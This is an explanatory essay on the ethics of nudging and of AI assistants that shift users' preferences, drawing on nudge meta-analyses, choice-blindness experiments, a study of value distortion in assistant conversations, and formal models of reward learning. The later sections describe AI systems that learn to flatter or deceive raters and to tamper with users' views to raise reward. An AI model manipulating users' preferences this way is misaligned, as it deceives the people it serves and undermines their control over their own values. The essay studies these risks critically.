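Maya's meal planner influences her mostly by arranging her options. Governments and employers have long done the same thing deliberately. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters people's choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost much, such as putting the fruit before the desserts in a cafeteria. The debate over nudges has shown that nobody can present options neutrally, but not that a planner may use whichever presentation will change what people want. Several of the best defences of nudging also don't cover software that adapts to one person.

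### Why some presentation is unavoidable

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein are the best-known advocates of nudging. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), they imagine a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She could choose the order she thinks best for her customers, a random order, or the order that would make them as fat as possible. She can't avoid choosing, since the food has to go somewhere, and Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would prefer a random or malicious order to a well-intentioned one.

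Defaults, the outcomes people get if they do nothing, can have large effects. In one study, 49 percent of employees initially joined the company's retirement plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86 percent when the company enrolled everyone who didn't opt out. Requiring employees to choose between joining and declining isn't neutral either. More of them enrol than when they have to sign up, but fewer than when enrolment is automatic, and many would rather not have to choose.

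This is a good argument against the view that Maya's planner could avoid influencing her. But it shows only that the director will affect what people eat, not that she has to aim at an effect. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that rational persuasion leaves people in control of their own deliberation. If a planner instead exploits known quirks of decision-making, they said, people's choices partly reflect the planner's tactics and not just their own view of the options, even though every option is still open. A planner that sorted Maya's recipes alphabetically would also influence her, and she would probably cook more aubergine than turnip, but nobody would be using the order to steer her choices.

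### Better off by whose judgement?

Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", a condition meant to keep planners from imposing their own tastes. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Robert Sugden (2016) objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of this phrase. One is what a person would choose with full information, full attention, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. This meaning could justify a great many nudges, but it relies on the judgement of an imaginary person and so has all the difficulties of idealized preferences. The other is what a person already thinks but fails to act on. For example, Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from dinner guests who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that those guests wanted the nudge, but he doubts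 that most people who eat badly want to be nudged.

His example is Jane, who is overweight, knows the medical advice, and usually takes the cake. She might say that she can't resist it. But she might instead say that she loves sweet food and doesn't much want to live to be very old, that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives, or that the experts will have changed their minds in a few years. Some of these are bad reasons, but if she gives them, she isn't admitting that she chooses against her own judgement. A director who moves the cake out of sight therefore can't claim to be acting on her judgement.

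In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) replied that many nudges clearly meet the standard. Some help people do what they already want to do, such as text messages that remind heart patients to take their pills. Others help people who know they lack self-control. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70 percent said they had any self-control issue at all. Sugden answered in a 2017 rejoinder that the question set a very low bar, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He preferred to count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week.

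The hard cases are nudges that create the preference. In Sunstein's examples, Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with thin coverage, and she likes it. She would also have liked an expensive plan with fuller coverage if that had been the default. Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasises what he could lose without it, but he would have refused if the doctor had emphasised what he could lose by having it. Both will think themselves better off whichever way the nudge goes. Sunstein concedes that the standard can't settle which outcome is better and that someone has to assess the person's welfare directly. He maintains that the standard still rules out some nudges, such as a cafeteria layout that leads people to salads they dislike.

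Sugden thinks even this is too generous. Thomas is content while he sees the operation as his doctor described it, but he may wish he had refused if he reads a website with the opposite emphasis just before surgery. Because his judgement depends on the framing, we can't use it to decide which framing to choose.

Sugden is right about such cases, and much of what a meal planner does to Maya is like them. If it puts lentils at the top of her list for a year, she may be glad of it, but she may be equally glad if it puts lamb there instead. The planner therefore can't use her retrospective endorsement to choose between them. Her judgement is still useful as a veto, because the planner should drop dishes she ends up hating.

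### Could she notice the nudge and resist it?

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens proposed a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing what people want. A watchful person should be able to spot each particular nudge, so that everyone can "unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so" (quoted in Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*). A government can't meet this standard just by announcing that it uses nudges. Fruit at the front of a cafeteria meets it because anyone can see where the fruit is. A line about healthy eating in the planner's terms of service wouldn't be enough, because Maya still wouldn't know that tonight's list had left out the lasagne.

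Bovens also suspected that nudges "work best in the dark", but the evidence suggests that defaults still influence people who are told about them. In a 2015 experiment, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default answer. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose and others afterwards, when they could revise their choices. The default still influenced both groups.

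Bruns and colleagues combined 117 results from 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with undisclosed ones. On average, disclosed nudges changed behaviour more, but the researchers found no significant difference among studies that also had a group with no nudge. Defaults accounted for 88 percent of the results, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. Planners can probably disclose a default without weakening it much, but we know little about how disclosure affects other nudges.

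Unlike disclosing a default, telling people what a political chatbot was trying to do cut its influence by about half. An argument loses force when you distrust its source. A default may work partly by saving effort, and it saves just as much effort once you know about it. If that is the explanation, Maya could stick with a disclosed default without approving of it. The company that sets her defaults would also lose little by telling her about them, so it has a poor excuse for keeping them secret.

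The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed what they call boosting, which improves people's ability to decide, whereas nudging changes their surroundings. One example is teaching patients to restate a percentage risk as a number of people out of a thousand. An assistant could boost Maya by teaching her to cook three good meals without meat and to estimate a dish's effect on the climate from its main ingredient. It would need her cooperation, so it could hardly do this in secret, and she would keep the skills if she deleted the app. She could also use them to decide that the Sunday lamb is worth its effect on the climate.

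Boosting takes time and effort, and the assistant still chooses what to teach, but it probably suits a diet better than nudging does. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) argues that nudges suit choices people make once, such as joining a pension plan, and that repeated behaviour tends to lapse when the nudge stops, unless it has become a habit. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested this prediction directly.

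### How large the effects are

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and reported that nudges change behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations on average. Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that work, however, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data using several models of this bias. They did so once with all the results and once with only the most precise result from each study:

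| Type of nudge | Before correction | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Changing how a choice is structured, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nudges about food, of any type | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than its results justify. For nudges as a whole, the corrected results are about as compatible with a small effect as with none, and the most precise results slightly favour an effect. Of the three types of nudge, only information and assistance have good evidence against an average effect. When Maier and colleagues sorted the studies by subject, they also found evidence against an average effect in health, the environment and, most strongly, finance. Szaszi,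 Higney and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data by another method in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. Their average was −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

Larger studies have not restored the original estimate. Hu and colleagues (2025), as reported in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, pooled 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27. It hardly changed under one correction for publication bias, but fell to 0.004 when they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. They warn that such corrections can make the estimate too low. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 6,327 randomised trials of nudges, boosts and incentives, and found an average effect of 0.17, which fell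 to 0.06 after correction.

Results on particular topics are no more encouraging. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for publication bias and reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covered 89 studies of messages about what other people do and, after correction, found no effect on health behaviour. One of Sunstein's examples of a successful nudge is a student who drinks less after reading such a message.

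*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) describes how DellaVigna and Linos compared published experiments with 126 trials by two large American nudge units. The published nudges changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average and the units' nudges by 1.4. The units' figure may be the most useful because DellaVigna and Linos had access to every result from their trials, so selective publication could not skew it.

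Some nudges can be very effective even if the average effect is low. Automatic enrolment raised initial membership of the retirement plan by 37 percentage points. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that an average across such different interventions is often meaningless.

Dung and other ethicists have noticed that a nudge has to work to be worth using, but that people may be unable to resist one that works too well. Most nudges are weak and so may be easier to resist, but Dung argues that some ethical objections, such as secrecy, are just as strong when the effect is small, while the benefits that might have outweighed those objections shrink.

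### When the nudge adapts to one person

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for nudging by software that uses data about a person to shape her options and keeps adjusting them as she responds. A cafeteria has one layout for everybody and may keep it for years, while Maya's planner can rearrange her options at every meal, record what she picks, and change them again.

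A fixed default may change people's behavior once and then have little further effect, but an adaptive planner can wait until Maya is used to two meatless dinners a week and then start on a third. Thaler and Sunstein describe a gradual scheme in which employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to try it, those who joined went from saving 3.5 percent of their pay to 11.6 percent in a little over two years. This scheme is easier to defend because the employees knew the schedule when they signed up, whereas Maya may not know that her planner has one.

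Most ordinary nudges are also public. Anyone can look at the cafeteria and complain, and a researcher can try a different layout. Only Maya sees her list, and she sees only one version, so she has nothing to compare it with. To meet Bovens's standard, the planner would have to show her what it had moved or removed tonight, and why.

A nudge that is identical for everyone can't target one person's weak moments, but the planner could learn that Maya accepts almost anything at nine in the evening after a long day, and save its boldest suggestions for then. Uniform nudges don't suit everyone, though. Thaler and Sunstein acknowledge that automatic enrolment may hurt employees who are short of cash, and a system that knew who they were could leave them out. The objection is therefore to personalisation that looks for the points where Maya gives way, rather than the kind that serves aims she already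 has. Sunstein compares nudging to a satnav, which picks the route after the driver has picked the destination, but a planner that changes what Maya wants to eat changes the destination.

None of this shows that hypernudges are powerful. Seven weeks of X's personalised feed moved attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, close to the higher of Maier and colleagues' corrected averages for the effect of nudges on behaviour. *Emotion Beyond Bias* also cites evidence that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option. If so, the planner could more easily get Maya to cook vegetarian meals she already likes than put her off lamb. But averages for fixed nudges are a poor guide to a system that can try hundreds of arrangements and keep those that work on her, so its designers can't assume that its influence is small.

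The planner's influence is also harder to refuse than a retirement plan, which an employee can leave by opting out once. If Maya swaps the lentils for lamb, the planner records the swap and offers a different lentil dish the next day. She has to keep refusing, and each refusal gives the planner more data for its next attempt. She can delete the app, but she would also lose her shopping list.

Thaler and Sunstein suggest that planners who can't measure welfare directly might choose the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. A low opt-out rate is doubtful evidence of approval even for ordinary defaults, since Thaler and Sunstein think inertia may be the main reason people stay. It would also be a bad target for an adaptive planner, which could reduce refusals by wearing Maya down.

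## Do consent and the chance to undo a change make it acceptable?

If a low opt-out rate doesn't show that Maya approves of how her planner is changing her, the planner could ask her. She could consent before, during or after the change, and keep the right to undo it. Specific consent in advance does the most to justify a change. Later approval does much less, because a system that changes what Maya wants may also change what she approves of. An exit button lets her stop the planner, but it won't restore her old preferences or make her want them back.

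### Consent before the change

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without wrecking his ship, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The crew doesn't wrong him by obeying. Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* that even people who value free choice absolutely can accept some kinds of paternalism. Odysseus's case is probably the easiest kind to accept, because the crew is carrying out his own choice.

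Maya could ask for her late-night bacon orders to be refused, as Alice asked her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food. This would work best if, like Odysseus, she knew what would tempt her, expected the temptation to pass, and said when the restriction should end.

Asking an assistant to change one's values differs from Odysseus asking his crew to keep him tied to the mast. Suppose Maya tells an assistant in January, "Get me to 70 by June, and don't let me talk you out of it." By March she is at 50 and wants to stop. Odysseus's crew could be sure that the song caused his begging, but the assistant can't be sure what caused Maya's second thoughts. They may come from a craving for lamb or from her first clear view of where the programme is taking her. Her January instruction doesn't help the assistant tell which, because she gave it before she had seen what she sees in March. The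 assistant should therefore let her withdraw. If she wants protection against weak moments, she can ask in advance that a withdrawal count only if she repeats it the next morning.

Odysseus also has the same values before and after the song, so he can judge his crew by the standards he started with. But if Maya's programme succeeds, she will judge it partly by standards she acquired through it.

Her consent also has to be specific enough to rule something out. She might agree to any of these:

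- "We may personalise your experience."
- "You may talk to me about meat."
- "Until June, you may argue with me about meat on Sundays, using evidence with sources. Don't flatter me or hide any dishes."
- "Take me to 70."

The first agreement would cover almost anything, including a filter that Maya has never imagined and so couldn't have refused. The last specifies an outcome but would permit the faked slaughterhouse video. The agreement about Sundays is the best of the four, although it doesn't specify what she will end up preferring. If L. A. Paul is right that we can't fully evaluate an experience that will change what we care about, consent to an outcome is always partly uninformed. But Maya can still understand a method before it starts, just as a student who enrols in a philosophy course can agree to readings and arguments without being expected to accept their conclusions in advance.

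The agreement should state what the assistant is trying to achieve, because people shifted only half as much when they knew a chatbot's aim and instructions. It should also lapse when the method changes. If the assistant discovers that guilt persuades Maya better than evidence does, it needs to ask her again before using guilt.

### Does continued use count as consent?

Suppose Maya never agreed to anything specific but has opened her planner every evening for a year. The company might say that she consents each time. That she keeps using it is some evidence that she likes the planner, but the evidence is weaker if she doesn't know what the planner is doing, or if she would lose a year of saved recipes by leaving.

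Some people also keep using an assistant while saying that they want to stop. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. One group of users kept asking for reassurance after promising to stop. In another group, who described the AI as their main or only emotional outlet, about half called this a problem but continued. Such cases are uncommon. The researchers found moderate or severe dependence in 3,850 conversations, about one in 390. But these users' return shows how strongly the assistant attracts them, and it may be little evidence of whether they consent.

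The study is also the best evidence on whether everyday conversations distort people's values. The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 and, to protect privacy, had AI models read them. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe" on several scales. On 50 other conversations, 74 percent of its ratings matched a person's exactly and 96 percent were within one level.

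Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of harm: false beliefs about the world, value judgements that aren't authentically the user's, and actions that don't fit the user's values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values, they mainly measured the potential for harm. For values, they rated how far the user was handing moral judgements over to the AI. The rating would be mild at most if Maya asked once whether it was rude to refuse her mother's lamb, moderate if she regularly asked the assistant whether she was a good person and accepted its verdicts, and severe if she said that she trusted only its ethical guidance.

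The potential for value distortion was moderate or severe in 7,883 conversations, about one in 190. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Most often, the AI judged someone in the user's life, for instance by calling a partner toxic. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. Potential harm of any of the three kinds was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it appeared in about 8 percent, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

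A conversation counted as *actual* value distortion only if the user adopted a moral stance from the AI and later expressed regret, discomfort or rejection of it because of the AI's influence. The researchers excluded genuine moral learning, in which someone thinks over what the AI said and feels that the new view represents her own values, even if it reverses her old one. Signs of learning included arguing back, feeling relief or clarity, and saying "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me".

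They found no cases of actual value distortion, but they did find signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that users had acted on the AI's guidance and regretted it in 0.018 percent.

The zero is much less reassuring than it looks, because the model read each conversation on its own and could detect regret only if the user expressed it there. Few people who come to regret a moral view would return to the same chat to say so. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before they notice. Even a longer study would give a perfectly successful manipulator the same score of zero as a harmless assistant. If an assistant moved Maya to 5 and left her delighted, she would express no regret, and her delight might even be mistaken for moral learning.

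Users' ratings raise the same difficulty. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs up to about 80 percent. The share was higher than average among conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm, including value distortion. This may be because people enjoy firm verdicts, or because those who ask for them sincerely want to defer to someone. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

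When users had adopted false beliefs, their ratings were also above average. When they had acted on the AI's guidance and regretted it, ratings were far below average. The definitions explain part of this contrast, because the model looked for conviction in the first case and regret in the second. Even so, it suggests that ratings depend on whether people notice the harm. (The paper reports low ratings for actual value distortion as well, but its appendix says that the researchers found no positive examples when they developed that measure, so this result deserves little weight.)

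### Approval after the change

Many people are later grateful for an interference they resisted at the time. Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly to protect or promote that person's welfare. Such an act seems to violate a right, but Carter argues that the person's actual consent can justify it. The consent may come before or after the act, and it is even enough that the person is disposed to consent afterwards, when asked or given further information. On this account, you do not wrong a stranger by dragging him off a bridge if he thanks you when he learns that it was about to collapse.

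Carter wrote about coercion, which Maya's assistant doesn't use, but the idea is attractive for persuasion too because it relies on the verdict of a real person rather than an imaginary, fully informed adviser. The philosopher Eric Chwang quotes a similar account of parenting as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. He also reports that critics found many faults in Carter's defence.

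The main fault here is that an assistant that bets on a person's later approval can influence whether she gives it. Maya would probably approve whether it had moved her to 70 or to 5. The stranger who was dragged off the bridge is a better judge of what happened to him, because it didn't change how much he valued his life.

Someone who agrees with Carter could refuse to count approval that the intervention itself produced. But an intervention that changes what Maya values will nearly always affect whether she approves of it. This is true of both an evening of accurate answers and a year of flattery. To accept her approval in one case and reject it in the other, we would need a separate test of which ways of producing approval are fair. Her approval would then add little, because that test would mostly decide whether the change was acceptable.

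### Defending an answer you never gave

Psychologists in Sweden have shown how easily people come to defend a view they didn't hold. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how they sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. People who didn't notice the swap, a failure the researchers call *choice blindness*, gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

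Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed some of the moral opinions people gave in a survey. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies such as government surveillance of e-mail. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper glued to the questionnaire came off and exposed reworded statements underneath. Two of these reversed the original meaning, for example by replacing "forbidden" with "permitted", so the person's rating now expressed the opposite opinion. The researchers then asked participants to read these answers aloud and explain them.

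Participants noticed or corrected only 47 percent of the reversals, even counting cases where they claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original views judged that 53 percent had argued unequivocally for the opposite view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Even participants who had chosen an end of the scale missed the reversal about a third of the time.

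Hall and colleagues told everyone about the trick at the end, so they couldn't see whether the new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). In two experiments, 140 and 232 people rated political proposals on a tablet, on a scale equivalent to 0 to 100. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to confirm the answers they saw, and half also had to explain them. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

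Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table gives the combined estimates of how far they moved toward the false answer:

| What the participant did with the altered answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it | 3 to 4 points | about 2 points |
| Accepted and confirmed it | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Accepted and explained it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

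Nobody had argued with these people or given them any new information. They persuaded themselves, and those who explained the false answer moved furthest.

The trick's effect looks somewhat larger in the table than it was, because the people who accepted an altered answer had been less confident about it from the start. The fairest comparison is between all altered answers, including the corrected ones, and the answers that the software left alone, because it chose at random which to alter. By that measure the effect was 12 to 13 points at first and 5 to 7 after a week. Explaining an answer made no significant difference by that measure either, so its effect is less certain than the trick's. People also seem not to fully adopt the false answers. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that participants in Argentina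 were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. Their voting intentions also stayed the same, unlike those of participants in an earlier Swedish study.

These experiments show that a sincere and fluent defence of a view is weak evidence of how the person came to hold it. If Maya explains convincingly why she is now at 70, her assistant can't cite the explanation as proof that it treated her fairly. But the experiments don't refute Carter, because the participants approved of an opinion, whereas Carter asks people to approve of what someone did to them. Many participants might have objected to the trick once they knew about it.

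Maya's disapproval would be more informative than her approval, because a system that changes people's values tends to make them approve of the change. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that if you stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge without knowing that he would object, his later condemnation doesn't make that interference wrong, but it does make it wrong to interfere again. Likewise, if Maya says that she dislikes what the assistant has done to her, it should stop, even if it still believes that 70 is right.

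### Three parts of reversibility

Maya's ability to undo a change depends on whether she can stop the influence, whether her old view can return, and whether she would still want it to. A company may point out that she can leave whenever she likes, but that addresses only the first condition.

Suppose that she reaches 70 and then presses a button that turns the assistant off. The influence stops. She is still at 70.

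Maya's view may drift back by itself, as most of the shift did in the experiments on policy, or it may stay where it is, as people's opinions did when they turned off X's algorithm. If a false claim moved her, someone could correct it, although the researchers who reversed AI-induced conspiracy beliefs knew exactly which claims to rebut. Other changes are harder to undo. Suppose the story about the sow has left her with a lasting disgust at meat. She stops the influence and later decides that lamb from a good farm is fine. She would love to enjoy Sunday lunch again, but the smell still makes her feel sick.

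The opposite case is easier to miss. Maya still has her old recipes, her family still serves lamb, and nothing about it disgusts her. She could go back to 30 within a month, but she never tries because she now regards her old view as a mistake. That is normal if the assistant changed her mind fairly. But if it flattered her into the new view, she could still go back and would be just as unlikely to try. A working undo button therefore doesn't show whether the change was fair.

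A change can therefore be legitimate without being reversible. Maya can't unlearn what she now knows about beef and the climate, and we don't blame teachers for teaching pupils things they can't unlearn. Reversibility matters more when the method is doubtful or the assistant is unsure of the direction, because a mistake is then more likely and someone will need a way to correct it. The exit button is still worth having for Maya in March, when she is at 50 and has doubts, because it protects her as long as those doubts last.

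### A second opinion and a written record

If the changed Maya can't be the only judge of her own change, someone who hasn't changed might help. Her vegetarian sister will be pleased with 70, and a brother who loves lamb will be appalled, so asking either of them whether the new view is *right* won't settle much. They can better judge whether Maya still listens when someone disagrees with her, whether she can say what was good about the old lunches, and whether she has stopped seeing friends who eat meat. A relative may notice these things before she does.

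Such a relative shouldn't have a veto, because families often resist legitimate changes. Their concern could instead prompt the assistant to pause and show Maya what it has been doing. The check fails if the relative uses the same assistant and their preferences have shifted in the same direction.

A record of her earlier reasons would also help. Strandberg and colleagues cite research showing that when people's beliefs change, their memories of their old beliefs shift to match. At 70, Maya may honestly remember having started at 50. So before the Sunday conversations begin, she could write down why she is at 30: she loves the family lunches, she doubts the climate figures, and she can't cook vegetables. When she reads this in June, she can ask what happened to each reason. If she has checked the figures and learned to cook, she can account for much of the change. If the lunches have stopped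 mattering to her and she can't say why, that change is worth investigating.

Maya will read the note with her new values and may find her old reasons weak. The note would be more useful if it also described what would count as a bad sign, such as "If I stop going to Sunday lunch, something has gone wrong." At 70, Maya could still dismiss the warning, but she would know she was overruling her earlier self.

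Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, and that a model which remembers a user's values might be less likely to distort them. The check-ins seem sensible if someone also looks at what happened between them. The memory needs more care, because in the Swedish experiments a false record of people's own answers changed their opinions, and they accepted the record about half the time. An assistant that summarises Maya's values could change her opinions in the same way by accident, with one careless sentence beginning "As you told me in January". She should write the record in her own words and keep it where the assistant can't edit it.

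## What happens when an AI is trained to satisfy preferences it can change?

Maya's approval is weak evidence that her assistant treated her well, but companies train assistants partly to win approval. A system trained to please its user can score well by serving the preferences she has or by giving her preferences that are easier to serve. Formal models show that the second strategy often scores higher, and that choosing whose approval to count doesn't reliably prevent this. Experiments show that AI models learn to flatter and deceive whoever rates them, though there is much less evidence that they learn to change what real people want.

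### A model of a person who changes

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the system receives a reward, a number for how good that step was. In reinforcement learning, the system uses trial and error to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. In the standard model, the reward function is fixed, so what counts as good never changes.

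Carroll and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. It covers preferences, beliefs and moods together because current methods of learning rewards from people can't cleanly separate them. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. For Maya's planner, the outside state might be the contents of her fridge and the action tonight's suggestion, while θ would be her current attitude to meat.

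The paper's main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step it either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which returns him to his usual self. The two Bobs score these actions differently:

| Who is scoring | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual self | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

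Suppose the system tries to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. His usual self scores the first conspiracy video at −100, and the believer he becomes scores each later one at +100. After two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. After three steps it is 100, compared with 30. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him, although his usual self would score the first three steps at −300.

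More extreme scores wouldn't protect Bob for long. If his usual self scored the first video at −1,000, converting him would still give a higher total score from the thirteenth step on. Carroll and colleagues add that if his usual self may exaggerate scores to get his way, so may his converted self.

Most people would side with Bob's usual self, but the numbers alone don't justify that. The paper uses the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. The tired Diana scores the nudge at −100. Exercise energises her, and the energised Diana scores nudges at +100, including those she gets when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana. A formula that uses only the scores can't treat the two cases differently, so a designer who wants to protect Bob and help Diana has to give the system information about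 how each of them changes.

Adding up scores from different selves can even produce a result that every self rejects. In another of the paper's examples, a person's usual self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the system earns 20 points a step by keeping the person influenced and only 5 by leaving them alone, so it keeps influencing them. An assistant could do the same to Maya by putting her in a mood to rate everything highly.

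In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender to choose political content, rewarding it when simulated users engaged. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that they would engage more reliably with later ones matched to their new views. They call this "user tampering". The simulation was small, and its users were designed to be open to polarisation. It shows that a standard learning method will learn to exploit this susceptibility, but not how often real users have it.

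### Whose evaluation should count?

If adding up Bob's scores as he gives them leads to his conversion, perhaps a different Bob should do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | It permits any influence that ends in approval |
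| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging everything | It can lock in her first view, or make her miserable serving it |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter the natural course of her evaluations | It often permits little beyond inaction |
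| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | It ignores later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that self, and the system can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD ("unambiguous desirability") | Every self she could become, each with a veto | The vetoes often leave only inaction |

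Final reward scores the system's actions by the preferences people end up with. This seems reasonable if people grow wiser, but it also rewards the system for changing people so that they rate its actions more highly. It favours converting Bob even if the system acts only once, because Bob as a believer scores that action at +100, while his usual self would have scored inaction at only +10.

Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles a common way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare the chatbot's responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A rater judges a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered her or hidden something from her. The resemblance is loose because a rater usually spends only a few minutes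 on each response.

Initial reward avoids this problem by judging everything by the person's starting preferences, so the system gains nothing by changing them. If Bob starts as his usual self, the system leaves him alone. But if he starts as a believer, it keeps showing him conspiracy content and tries to draw him back if he loses interest, which is called lock-in. Retraining the system on his latest views may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

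The paper illustrates lock-in with a cooperative cooking game in which a robot helps a human player. The player at first cares only about serving finished soups, but comes to enjoy any task he does. A robot that maximises his initial preferences has a reason to stop him picking up a single onion, in case he discovers that he likes preparing soup too. Maya's planner would have a similar reason to keep her away from a good lentil curry.

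Privileged reward is the formal version of aiming at what a person would endorse. The designer picks the best-informed self, perhaps Maya at 70, and has the system maximise that self's evaluation. Even if the choice is right, the system may drive the actual person away from that self. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is one, he hates it. If the ambitious Derek's evaluation is the privileged one, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him writing, even though this turns him into someone who no longer has that ambition.

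The same could happen to Maya. Suppose that on reflection she would care more about farm animals than about her own evenings. An assistant that maximises this reflective evaluation might persuade her to spend every night campaigning. After six months she is exhausted, sick of the subject and down to 20, but her reflective self would still score the plan highly because the campaign has helped so many animals. Doing what someone's reflective self values is a different goal from helping them come to share those values, so a designer who wants the second has to specify it separately.

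### When every self has a veto

The last objective in the table avoids choosing between selves by allowing a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as inaction. From the allowed policies, the system picks one where any change that made it better for one self would make it worse for another.

This rule works when a person's different selves agree about enough. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. In two other cases, the rule requires the system to do nothing. Bob's usual self vetoes the conspiracy videos, which protects him, but the tired Diana vetoes the nudge that would help her.

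Selves that only a bad policy would create also get a veto. If an assistant *could* flatter Maya down to 5, the Maya at 5 has a say in whether it may help her reach 45 by honest means, and she will probably object. A more persuasive system can create more such selves, so the rule permits it to do less. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a looser test for nudges, which Carroll and colleagues describe as related to theirs. It requires that the person judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Under that test, only the Mayas at 30 and 45 would have to agree. The Maya at 45 might still approve because of how the assistant changed her, but her approval would no longer be enough without that of the Maya at 30.

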